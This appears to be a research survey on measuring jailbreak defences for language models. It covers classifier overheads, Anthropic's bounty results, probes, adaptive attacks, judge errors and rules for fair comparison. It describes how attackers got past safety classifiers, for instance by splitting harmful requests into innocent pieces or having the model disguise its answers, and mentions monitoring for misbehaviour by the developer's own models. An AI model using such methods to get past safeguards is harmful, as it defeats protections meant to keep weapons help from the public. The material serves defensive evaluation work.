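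The judge Niloy and Rahaman used for the defence tests was also faulty. It searched for refusal phrases written with straight apostrophes, so it counted "I can’t", with a curly apostrophe, as a successful jailbreak. At least 80 of the 472 successes it counted across the seven models were refusals of this kind. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate was 40.8% with this judge and 18.4% with a language model as judge. Niloy and Rahaman therefore call their defence results provisional, including the fall from 50% to 10% on Mistral with the reminder. Each of those two rates comes from only 20 prompts.

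### Inventors' own units

Researchers who propose a defence also choose how to report its computational overhead. The SmoothLLM paper compares the number of queries the defender makes with the much larger number an attacker needs, and the ProAttention paper counts operations within attention. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the extra seconds its defence takes on a very long prompt.

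The SafeEnd defence targets many-shot jailbreaking by adding one example of a harmful question and its refusal after the user's prompt. With 32 invented exchanges in the prompt, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 63.5% of the time without a defence and 4.2% with SafeEnd. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 9.0% to 9.2%.

| Defence | Training (hours) | Extra seconds on a prompt with 64 examples |
|---|---|---|
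| SafeEnd | – | 0.05 |
| Ten added examples of refusals | – | 0.3 |
| Perplexity filter | – | 0.9 |
| Goal prioritisation | – | 7.5 |
| MUSE (fine-tuning) | 4.2 | – |
| MTSA (fine-tuning) | 5.5 | – |

The choice of prompt favours SafeEnd over the perplexity filter. SafeEnd adds the same short text to every prompt, while the filter processes the whole prompt, so its running time grows with prompt length. On an ordinary chat message the gap would be much smaller. The comparison also omits the time for an undefended answer, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.9 seconds is a large or small increase.

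The time spent on fine-tuning is measured in hours of training and that of the other defences in seconds per request, so comparing them depends on the number of requests. If both ran on the same hardware, SafeEnd, at 0.05 seconds per request, would use more machine time than MTSA's 5.5 hours of training after 396,000 requests. However, customers can use SafeEnd without access to the model's weights, and it stopped far more attacks in these tests.

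### Where the benchmarks agree and disagree

The table shows how much time each kind of defence adds, and the order is broadly the same across the benchmarks. The columns come from different machines and prompts, so only the order within a column is meaningful.

| Kind of defence | Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Xu and colleagues | Luo and Han |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | – | +0.21 s | – |
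| Self-reminder | −10% | +1.36 s | −0.51 s |
| Classifiers with a short verdict | −1% | +0.82 s | +0.13 s |
| Perplexity filter | +8% | – | – |
| Separate model whose activations are classified | – | +3.23 s | – |
| Several guards, one of which reasons | – | – | +2.16 s |
| Second model that rewrites the answer | – | +29.68 s | – |
| SmoothLLM | +502% | – | – |

Added instructions and classifiers that give short verdicts add little time. Guards that write out their reasoning add more, and methods that regenerate whole answers add the most. Nobody timed Aligner and SmoothLLM on the same machine, so it is unknown which is faster. The ranking is different for memory, because SmoothLLM needs no second set of weights, while a large guard can take as much memory as the model it protects.

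The self-reminder shows why the order is only approximate. It saved time in two benchmarks by making answers shorter, but added more than a second in Security Cube. Its protection varied even more, from an 18% reduction in attack success in Luo and Han's tests to 91% on Llama 3 in Xu and colleagues' tests. An added instruction can only work through the safety training the model already has, so results on one model do not reliably predict results on another.

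Studies also report different losses of accuracy with Llama Guard. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1's score fell from 0.53 to 0.15 on health questions and from 0.31 to 0.09 on law questions. Xu and colleagues saw almost no loss on their tasks, and Luo and Han measured a 4.1% loss in answer quality. Llama Guard can only pass or block an answer, so it would have had to block most answers about health and law to cause the fall that Zhang and colleagues found. That is hard to reconcile with the same system's refusal of 2.8% of ordinary requests, so a scoring error seems more likely.

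Other disagreements arise because researchers give different methods the same name. Chen and colleagues' goal prioritisation generates five answers and ranks them, which adds 7.5 seconds. Zhang and colleagues' version adds about 740 tokens of instructions and barely changes the time on the same model. Niloy and Rahaman's "perplexity filter" scores unusual characters and signs of encoding instead of calculating perplexity. It stopped no attacks and blocked no harmless prompts, whereas Zhang and colleagues' filter blocked nearly half of ordinary requests.

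None of these five studies includes a defence that changes the model's architecture. The closest are circuit breakers, MUSE and MTSA, which change only the weights. The studies also report no jailbreak results for SmoothLLM. Zhang and colleagues tested it only on plain questions, Xu and colleagues classified it without testing it, and Luo and Han dropped it because of its effect on answer quality.

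## Measurements from deployed safety classifiers

The benchmarks above used small open models and published prompts. A company with its own chatbot can also test a defence on its customers' messages and pay people to attack the finished system. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures from such tests, for classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

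### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The constitution lists the subjects that the model may help with, such as explaining school chemistry, and those it may not, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for each subject. The developers then translate and paraphrase these, wrap them in known jailbreaks, and fine-tune two classifiers on the results and on harmless requests.

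The input classifier checks the prompt, and the output classifier checks the answer as the main model writes it. After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Because the answer is checked as it is written, users see the first words almost at once, unlike with SmoothLLM.

Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned both prototype classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded. This was expensive, and the system refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. For the next version, they built the classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, expanded the list of permitted subjects and reset the thresholds. This version, which covered only chemical weapons, cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and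 increased inference cost by 23.7%.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7% by applying assumed costs per token to a random sample of Claude.ai queries and assuming that the classifiers ran efficiently. The 0.38-point increase corresponds to 19 of 5,000 sampled conversations, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the paper, describes it as not statistically significant. A random sample also contains few questions about chemistry, where false alarms rose more noticeably. When the researchers applied the improved method to all CBRN weapons, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%.

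The 4.4% figure may make the classifiers look slightly better than they are, because the researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their own jailbreak collection, within limits on false alarms. The collection included attacks that were new to the classifiers and attacks designed to get past them.

### What human testers achieved

Sharma and colleagues also offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. The 183 people who made a serious attempt at the ten questions spent an estimated 4,720 hours on them (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports included answers to all ten questions, even though an answer needed only half the detail an unprotected model would give. When answers had to match the unprotected model's detail, no report included more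 than five that counted.

These people were attacking the prototype, which refused nearly half of its traffic, so the result applies to that version. In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people got past at least one question and spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

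The public test was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could normally respond to a new attack.

In a sample of prompts from the bounty, 14% succeeded against safety training alone, 2% succeeded when the input classifier was added, and 0.5% succeeded against both classifiers together. The testers also exposed a software fault unrelated to the classifiers' accuracy. For a time, the software kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which made one report look like a universal jailbreak.

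### Monitors that reuse the model's activations

A separate classifier computes its own representation of a text, although the main model has already computed one. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested two ways to avoid this duplication. One is a linear probe, which computes a score as a weighted sum of the main model's activations, using learned weights. The other retrains a copy of the main model's last layer as a classifier, which takes its input from the original model's earlier layers.

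The probe gives a score sₜ for every token of the prompt, and the developer has to turn these into a single verdict. The average works badly for long prompts because a short harmful passage hardly affects it. A moving average avoids this:

EMAₜ = 0.5 × sₜ + 0.5 × EMAₜ₋₁

The verdict depends on the moving average's highest value. If ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 1 and the rest score 0, the plain average is 0.01, but the moving average reaches 0.999.

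Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared these methods with separate classifiers of several sizes, all looking for requests about biological weapons. Costs are percentages of the main model's operations:

| Method | Added cost (%) | Detection compared with separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain average | 0.1 | Worse than one costing 0.6% |
| Probe, moving average | 0.1 | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
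| Probe after an added question about harm | 3 | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25 | Slightly better than one costing 25% |

The inference costs of the retrained layer and the first two probes are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture secret. All the detectors read only the prompt. Some of the attacks in the test came from human testers, but they had been attacking other classifiers, so the test covered only transfer attacks. The researchers warn that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because probes depend on the model that the attacker is manipulating.

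### Constitutional Classifiers++

Further testing of the first system found two kinds of attack that got past it. Some attackers split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, which the main model put back together. Others had the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier, which never saw the prompt, could not recognise it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks of this type can also make the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other.

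Their new system took shape in three steps:

1. An exchange classifier replaced the two separate ones. It reads the answer together with the prompt, which makes disguises easier to detect. It cost 50% more than the old pair because a larger model now had to read the answers.
2. A smaller classifier, about a third as expensive, read everything first and passed on about 10% of the traffic to the stronger one. Since a false alarm at this stage led to a second check instead of a refusal, the small classifier could be oversensitive.
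3. A linear probe replaced the small classifier. It reads activations from all the main model's layers and averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so that a single odd token cannot trigger it. For the 5.5% of traffic that it passes on, the final score is 55% the probe's and 45% the stronger classifier's.

Combining the scores helps because the two detectors make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded attack conversations, the probe alone did almost as well as the stronger classifier, and the combination did better than either.

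Human testers attacked each version. A finding counted as high-risk if one method obtained answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| System | Classifier cost (first generation = 100) | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per 100,000 attempts | Traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073 |
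| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier first | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036 |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050 |

Testers found no universal jailbreak in the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues call this the strongest result of the four, but the system's rate of findings is based on a single finding and is therefore very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 2.8 findings per 100,000 attempts, which includes the first generation's rate of 1.9. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the new one would still occur about 15% of the time. The bounty's questions and rewards also changed between campaigns, as did the Claude model behind the classifiers. The data are good evidence that the system came to need far less compute without becoming much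 less robust, but weaker evidence that it became more robust.

### The cost of a two-stage system

The cost of checking a harmless request with two classifiers is

C = C₁ + f × C₂

where C₁ is the cost of the first stage, f is the share of requests that it passes on and C₂ is the cost of the second stage. Harmful requests are too rare in ordinary traffic to affect the total much. With the stronger classifier's cost set to 1, the published figures give:

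| First stage | C₁ | f | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Small classifier | 0.33 | 10% | 0.43 |
| Probe | Almost 0 | 5.5% | 0.055 |

The small classifier accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or 77%, matching the share Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report. A stronger filter would therefore have saved little more, since the screening itself made up most of the cost. Replacing the small classifier with a probe divides the cost by 7.9, compared with the paper's figure of about eight.

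The total reduction from the exchange classifier to the final system is about 43-fold. An updated classifier and better software account for a factor of three, and the small first stage contributes another factor of 1.8. The formula predicts 2.3 for the first stage, but its inputs are rounded. The probe accounts for the remaining factor of eight.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. This is roughly what the older figure implies, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to a main model that needs less computation. In the earlier example of an answer costing 1.8 cents, a 23.7% overhead adds 0.4 cents, a 1% overhead adds less than 0.02 cents, and SmoothLLM with ten copies adds 15.8 cents.

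When the first stage uses almost no compute, the compute needed for checking depends mainly on f, which varies between customers. A chemistry laboratory's requests would probably trigger the second stage far more than 5.5% of the time. If every request did so, checking would take 18 times the average compute. A developer can lower f by raising the probe's threshold, but more attacks then bypass the stronger classifier.

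### How often the new system refuses

The refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, in which the system flagged 0.05% of queries. A system in shadow deployment normally scores real requests without acting on the results. Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, so the rate for harmless requests could be lower.

This is about a third lower than the rate for the researchers' own version of the first-generation system, which refused 0.073% of production traffic, as the table of the four systems shows. Anthropic calls it an 87% drop from the original system, but that compares it with the 0.38 points of early 2025, which is a poor baseline because it came from different thresholds and a small sample. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

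### Is a probe part of the model?

A probe can be classed as a run-time method because it works while the model is answering and leaves the model's weights and operations unchanged. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that attaches probes to models inside a standard serving program. The operator can run a probe inline, where it can stop an answer before the next token, or asynchronously, where it adds no delay but may react too late.

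A probe still has the main limitations of a built-in defence, since API customers cannot add one and the developer has to train a new probe for each model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues considered training the main model itself to resist attacks, as circuit breakers do, but this can harm its other abilities and makes the defence harder to update. Using a probe or a retrained copy of a layer keeps the defence separate from the main model.

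Probes also add about as little compute as the least demanding built-in defences. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. The model itself needs 54 billion, so the probe adds 0.0007%, while ProAttention adds several per cent even on short texts. SmoothLLM repeats the model's computation, whereas a probe reuses it, and this difference predicts how much compute a defence adds better than whether the defence counts as built-in or run-time.

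A model can also reuse its own KV cache to judge a conversation. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, add a short instruction after each of Claude's answers, and Claude writes a brief safety assessment. The conversation is already in the cache, so the only extra work is processing the instruction and generating a few output tokens. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Anthropic has used the method since June 2026. That false-positive rate would be high for a filter that refuses requests, but the assessment comes after the answer and helps Anthropic find misuse that its other methods have missed.

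### Figures from other developers

Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that allows a request if the probe's score is low, blocks it if the score is high, and sends the cases in between to a language model. This combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Assuming the probe costs almost nothing to run, the two-stage formula implies that about 2% of requests reached the language model. At another setting, 8% did, which would cost about a twelfth as much as checking every request with the language model.

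Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones until Kramár and colleagues changed the probe's design. Their methods did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. This result fits poorly with Anthropic's statement that probes are harder to fool because internal activations are difficult to manipulate. Anthropic's human tests cannot show whether probes alone are harder to fool, because the testers attacked a probe and a classifier together.

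The AI company Reflection AI measured how much a probe slows down a busy server (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*). It attached a 350,000-parameter probe to Beam, a model that uses 23 billion parameters per token. The probe adds about 0.0015% to the model's operations, but with 64 simultaneous users on four graphics chips, it reduced the server's output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The server held back each token until its score was ready, and the probe competed with the model for the same chip.

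Moving the probe to a fifth chip cut the loss from 4.8% to 0.6%. But the five chips together did slightly less work than four had done without the probe, so output per chip fell by about 20%. Unless several servers share the extra chip, an operator would do better to keep the probe on the original four.

Beam's probe also shows how much detection depends on the threshold. Alfano and colleagues set two thresholds to flag at most 5% or 1% of a difficult set of harmless sessions:

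| | 5% threshold | 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages detected (%) | 93.1 | 65.0 |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged (%) | 0.56 | 0.09 |

They then replayed successful attacks on Beam, and the success rate at the 5% threshold fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacking program had received no feedback from the probe, so these were transfer attacks. Even so, the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour.

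OpenAI also checks in stages. According to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, a quick filter looks for dangerous subjects such as biology, and a classifier that uses more compute examines what the filter flags. OpenAI's best-known overhead figure, about 20% extra compute, is for monitoring that the company announced when it paused some of its training (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes its internal monitoring as a series of layers that starts with activation probes, followed by a reviewing model and an investigating agent. These layers look for misbehaviour by OpenAI's own models, so the 20% is not the overhead of a jailbreak filter.

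### Who can check the results

Outsiders cannot repeat most of these measurements because Anthropic and Google control the traffic, the classifiers and the thresholds, and Anthropic leaves out some details for security reasons. The measurements also cover a narrow range of harms. A classifier trained on CBRN weapons does not protect against requests for help with fraud, and a general filter would have to judge many more borderline cases, which could raise both f and the refusal rate.

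*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes continuing tests of the company's systems by the two countries' government AI institutes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues thank both institutes for attacking versions of the new classifiers. They add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty, using automated tools and a great deal of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the version that runs the small classifier first. Bounty participants had found no universal jailbreak that drew answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, so a bounty can miss what better-equipped attackers find.

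Automated attackers have since improved. Anthropic had planned to build one by January 2027 that outperforms the hundreds of people in its bounty programme, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* reported in October 2026 that it had done so. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！*, from the Chinese technology site 智东西 (2026), reports that people in a bounty on a biology classifier spent 430 hours over seven weeks and found a serious jailbreak for one of eight questions. The automated system found more serious jailbreaks than people had in 23 of 24 biology tests and equalled them in the last. The article also reports that the system broke through the cybersecurity safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours each.

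These results make the 1,736 hours of human testing less reassuring than they were in January 2026, and make other safeguards more important. Anthropic lists offline monitoring, access controls and rapid response to new jailbreaks alongside its real-time classifiers, but the 1% overhead covers only the classifiers.

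## What a fair comparison has to hold constant and report

Nobody appears to have tested an architectural defence and randomised smoothing on one system and measured protection, over-refusal and running cost together. Such a test could follow six rules:

1. Use the same model, settings and requests for every defence.
2. Give the attacker the same access and number of tries against each defence, and time to adapt to it.
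3. Use the same judge, and check its verdicts by hand for each defence.
4. Fix either the added computation or the over-refusal rate before comparing attack success rates.
5. Report operations, tokens, median and slowest-case latency, throughput, memory and training cost, for harmless requests and for attacks.
6. Give a confidence interval with every measured rate, and list certificates separately.

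### The same model and requests

Two tests of the same weights can give different results if their set-ups differ. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable set-ups. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on the template that marks where each message begins, the numerical precision of the weights and the characters GCG could use. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation), it was 47%. The 14-point range is wider than the 9.7 points that ProAttention's best single setting gained on average against adaptive attacks.

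A fair comparison also has to check that the requests it counts as harmful really are. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, read the 160 requests from a large published comparison of jailbreaks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. When a test counts requests like these as harmful, a defence scores better the more it over-refuses.

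A fair comparison should test a defence on attacks it was not trained against. Beyer and colleagues give the example of R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG. It also resisted other attacks that try to make the model begin its reply with the same words, but PAIR, which rewrites the whole request, still worked.

### Access and number of tries

Some published attacks assume that the attacker can rewrite the system prompt, which users of a hosted chatbot normally can't do. Luo and Han therefore let every attack control only the user's message, and gave attacks of the same kind the same number of queries. Their control results show why the number matters. They sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak at all, and counted a request as successful if any try worked:

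| Tries per request | 5 | 15 | 36 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (%) | 58 | 83 | 94 | 98 |
| GPT-3.5 (%) | 46 | 56 | 63 | 67 |
| Llama 2 (%) | 4 | 7 | 9 | 9 |

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for GCG, but gave the first attack 392 tries per request and GCG one. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so we cannot tell from these rates which attack is better. In their own test, they sent each request to Llama 2 7B 50 times without a jailbreak, using very random sampling, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks with about as many tries, though it used a different judge.

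A comparison of defences should report the attack success rate for one try and for the attacker's full budget, both measured with the sampling settings that real users get.

### Why the attacker must adapt

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that an adaptive attack has to come after the inventors have fully specified the defence. A fixed set of old jailbreaks cannot replace an adaptive attack. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that an attacker who reads each reply can learn where the defence works and where it fails, whereas the prompts in a fixed set never change.

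Trying one adaptive attack is not enough either. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) breaks thirteen published defences for neural-network classifiers. Almost all the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but they often reused one that had beaten an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its code, worked out which part the defence depended on, and attacked that part, using simpler attacks than those in the original papers.

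*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concluded that designing attacks tailored to each defence cannot be automated. That was reasonable at the time, but the success of Anthropic's automated attacker suggests that AI systems can now do much of this work. Language-model defences have fared no better than the older defences against adversarial examples. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attackers fully or substantially broke twelve well-known defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

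Different attacks may succeed on different requests, so evaluators should run several and count the defence as failing on a request if any attack succeeds. If two attacks each succeed on a different 20 of the same 100 requests, the defence fails on 40% of them, although the average success rate per attack is 20%.

### Defences that block gradients

One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, is built into the network. It keeps only the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which outputs survive, so the network's answer changes abruptly and the attacker can no longer use the gradient to tell which changes help. Inputs that fool the network may be as common as before, but a search that follows gradients, such as GCG, will miss them, so a low success rate for GCG would be weak evidence that the defence works.

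There are three ways to test such a system:

- Search without gradients, by comparing the system's responses to many candidate prompts.
- Replace the blocked operation with a smooth approximation, but only while calculating gradients.
- If the defence is random, average the gradient over many random draws.

SmoothLLM, which Hou and colleagues left out of their adaptive experiment, needs this kind of test, and ProAttention may need it too. With the MCP penalty, a token beyond the threshold has no weight, so a small change to it has little or no effect on the average, and the gradient gives GCG little information about how to bring the token back within range. If a search without gradients beats GCG on the same defended model, GCG's result overstated the defence's robustness.

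Giving attackers equal budgets can mean allowing them equal queries or equal computation. Testing one candidate prompt against SmoothLLM with ten copies takes ten model runs. With equal queries, the attacker can try as many candidates as against ProAttention but uses about ten times the computation. With equal computation, the attacker can try only about a tenth as many. Both results are worth reporting, because a user of a hosted model is mainly limited by queries, while someone with the weights is mainly limited by computation.

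### What an attack costs

A defence that attackers can break may still be useful if breaking it takes a lot of money or effort. Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the techniques they defeated may improve robustness, although only a strong adaptive test could show that.

Beyer and colleagues list queries per success, GPU time, money and operations as measures of an attacker's effort. Xu and colleagues count the tokens used by every model involved, including those that write the attack prompts. The total effort an attack takes matters more than the factor by which a defence multiplies it. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, PAIR takes 34 seconds on average to find a jailbreak and costs about three cents. A defence that raised this cost tenfold, to 30 cents, would deter almost nobody. The same tenfold increase would stop most people if the attack already took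 an expert a week.

The reported cost per successful attack should include spending on failed attempts. Suppose an attacker tries 100 requests, spending up to a dollar on each before giving up. Twenty succeed, after 40 cents each on average. Counting only those gives a cost of 40 cents per success, but the attacker spent $88 in all, or $4.40 per success.

It would also help to report the cost of reusing a known jailbreak, because attackers share prompts, and the number of suspicious requests an attacker has to send. Luo and Han note that repeated queries raise the risk of detection, so a defence that forces an attacker to make 200 tries instead of 20 gives the provider more chances to close the account.

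### Errors by the judge

Automated judges are least reliable on the strange answers that attacks and defences produce. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 answers that one judge had marked as harmful. They found only 1,437 (22%) harmful and the other 78% harmless, though the paper swaps the two percentages. On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges did little better than guessing. These results overstate how bad judges are in general, because the sample left out everything the first judge had marked as safe, including the plain refusals that judges get right. But in one test, correcting for false alarms moved best-of-N from the strongest attack to the weakest.

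Let s be the true attack success rate, t the share of real jailbreaks that the judge recognises and f the share of other answers that it wrongly flags. Then, as Chouldechova and colleagues explain, the expected result is

measured rate = t × s + f × (1 − s)

They give an example of two systems that are equally vulnerable and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The error rates below reproduce their figures:

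| | True rate (s) | Jailbreaks recognised (t) | Other answers flagged (f) | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| System B | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% |

False alarms matter most for strong defences. If the judge catches 90% of real jailbreaks (t) and wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers (f), a true jailbreak rate of 1% is measured as nearly 6%, and most of the recorded jailbreaks are mistakes. False alarms also build up over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on about 40% of requests after 50 tries at each.

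A defence can itself cause these errors. Circuit breakers tend to turn harmful answers into garbled text, and Beyer and colleagues cite evidence that judges wrongly count answers from such models as jailbreaks more often than answers from ordinary models. Judges can also miss harmful answers. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of harmful answers could raise the share a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points, so a safety reminder that made the model sound more cautious might look more effective than it is.

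Phrase searches, which Hou and colleagues used for ProAttention, have been unreliable measures of attack success. *PandaGuard* (2025) found much higher attack success with a phrase search than with language-model judges. Agreement between the two methods was only 0.07 to 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using several judges does not ensure accuracy, because judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were sometimes wrong even when they were nearly unanimous.

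Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence. If the sample includes answers that the judge called safe, it gives estimates of both t and f, and the formula can be solved for the true rate:

s = (measured rate − f) ÷ (t − f)

*A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the measured rate by the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. This removes the false alarms but leaves out the jailbreaks that the judge missed.

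### How many requests a test needs

If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the measured success rate is 50%, and Beyer and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. The success rates of two defences tested on separate samples of that size would have to differ by about 11 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Even if none of 100 attacks succeeds, the result is consistent with a true success rate of up to 3.6%.

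Evaluators need roughly 430 requests per defence to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% attack success rate from a 10% rate at the usual 5% significance level. Testing both defences on the same requests can reduce this number, because evaluators can then focus on the requests where the results differ. Sending 100 requests ten times each provides less information than sending 1,000 different requests, because a request that works once is likely to work again.

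As Beyer and colleagues acknowledge, a small sample is enough when the effect is very large. Fewer than 430 requests are enough to show that SmoothLLM stops most GCG suffixes prepared on an undefended model. But a small sample is not enough to choose between two defences that both stop most of them.

### Matching computation or over-refusal

Most defences have a setting that gives more protection in exchange for more compute or a less useful model, so comparing defences at one arbitrary setting can make either one look better. Hu and colleagues' test of Attention Sharpening had this problem.

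One way to make the comparison fair is to give every defence the same amount of computation. If the limit were twice what the undefended model uses, SmoothLLM could run two altered copies of the prompt, and another system could run a classifier about as large as the main model. The undefended model should also get the extra computation, to use for longer reasoning. Otherwise, the test cannot show whether the defence is a good use of it.

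This works badly for defences such as ProAttention that cannot use a large allowance. An evaluator can instead adjust each defence until it refuses the same share of harmless requests, say 0.5%, and then compare attack success and cost. The requests used for the adjustment must be separate from those in the final test. Answer quality must also be measured separately, because SmoothLLM can make an answer worse without refusing anything. Reporting results at several settings is better still, since operators want different balances.

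### Measuring the defender's cost

*The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) warns that no single measure of efficiency is sufficient, and that researchers can mislead readers, perhaps unknowingly, by reporting only the measures that favour their method. Operation counts do not depend on the machine, but *The Framework Tax* (2023) notes that they often fail to predict speed, partly because some operations are easier to run in parallel than others. An API customer can work out the bill from token counts.

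Latency comparisons should report the 99th percentile, the time that only 1% of requests exceed, as well as the median. Suppose a two-stage classifier sends 5% of requests to a second check that takes two seconds. The median barely moves and the average rises by 0.1 seconds, but one user in twenty waits two seconds longer. With smoothing, if each copy has a 1% chance of being slow, ten copies have a 9.6% chance of including at least one slow copy, which can delay the vote. Evaluators should also time the first token separately from the complete answer, and run the defences in random order on a server that has already warmed up, to avoid the error that Niloy and Rahaman found in their own timings.

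Throughput shows how much a defence slows a busy server. Evaluators have to keep the number of chips the same or report throughput per chip, since adding a chip can hide the slowdown. Memory determines how many users the server can handle at once. Evaluators should divide the training cost by the expected number of requests.

A fair comparison reports latency and compute separately for harmless requests and attacks. Refusals are short, so in a mixed average a defence that refuses too much appears to be fast and to use little compute. Figures for attacks matter because an attacker may deliberately send requests that trigger the most compute-intensive checks.

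### Certificates beside measured rates

A certificate gives an upper bound on the true attack success rate and a test gives a rough lower bound, but the two are comparable only if they cover the same attacks. This is easy for image classifiers, because the certificate and the test can use the same limit on changes to the pixels.

SmoothLLM's figures can't be compared in this way. The 99.4% of safe votes in the earlier example of Robey and colleagues' certificate applies only to k-unstable suffixes. PAIR, which had a 47% success rate on Vicuna, is a different kind of attack, so both numbers can be right. Averaging them, or ranking a defence with a 99.4% certificate above one that stopped 98% of attacks in a test, would be meaningless. A table should give the certificate its own column, with the attacks it covers and the assumption behind it, and report the measured rate with the attack, the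 number of tries and the sample size.

Attackers can also use changes that a sound proof doesn't cover. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes Shadow Attack, which Ghiasi and colleagues designed to break certified image classifiers with changes that are larger than the certificate covers but still hard for people to notice.

### Standard benchmarks

HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, gave researchers shared sets of harmful requests and shared judges. Before that, researchers often chose their own requests from AdvBench, which contains duplicates. HarmBench's test set has 400 requests. JailbreakBench has 100, ten in each of ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies, and records how many queries and tokens each attack uses.

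Both are becoming outdated. When Luo and Han tried their attacks on the strongest commercial models, almost none succeeded, which left too little to compare. Some other models answer JailbreakBench requests even without an attack, possibly because providers no longer forbid everything on the list.

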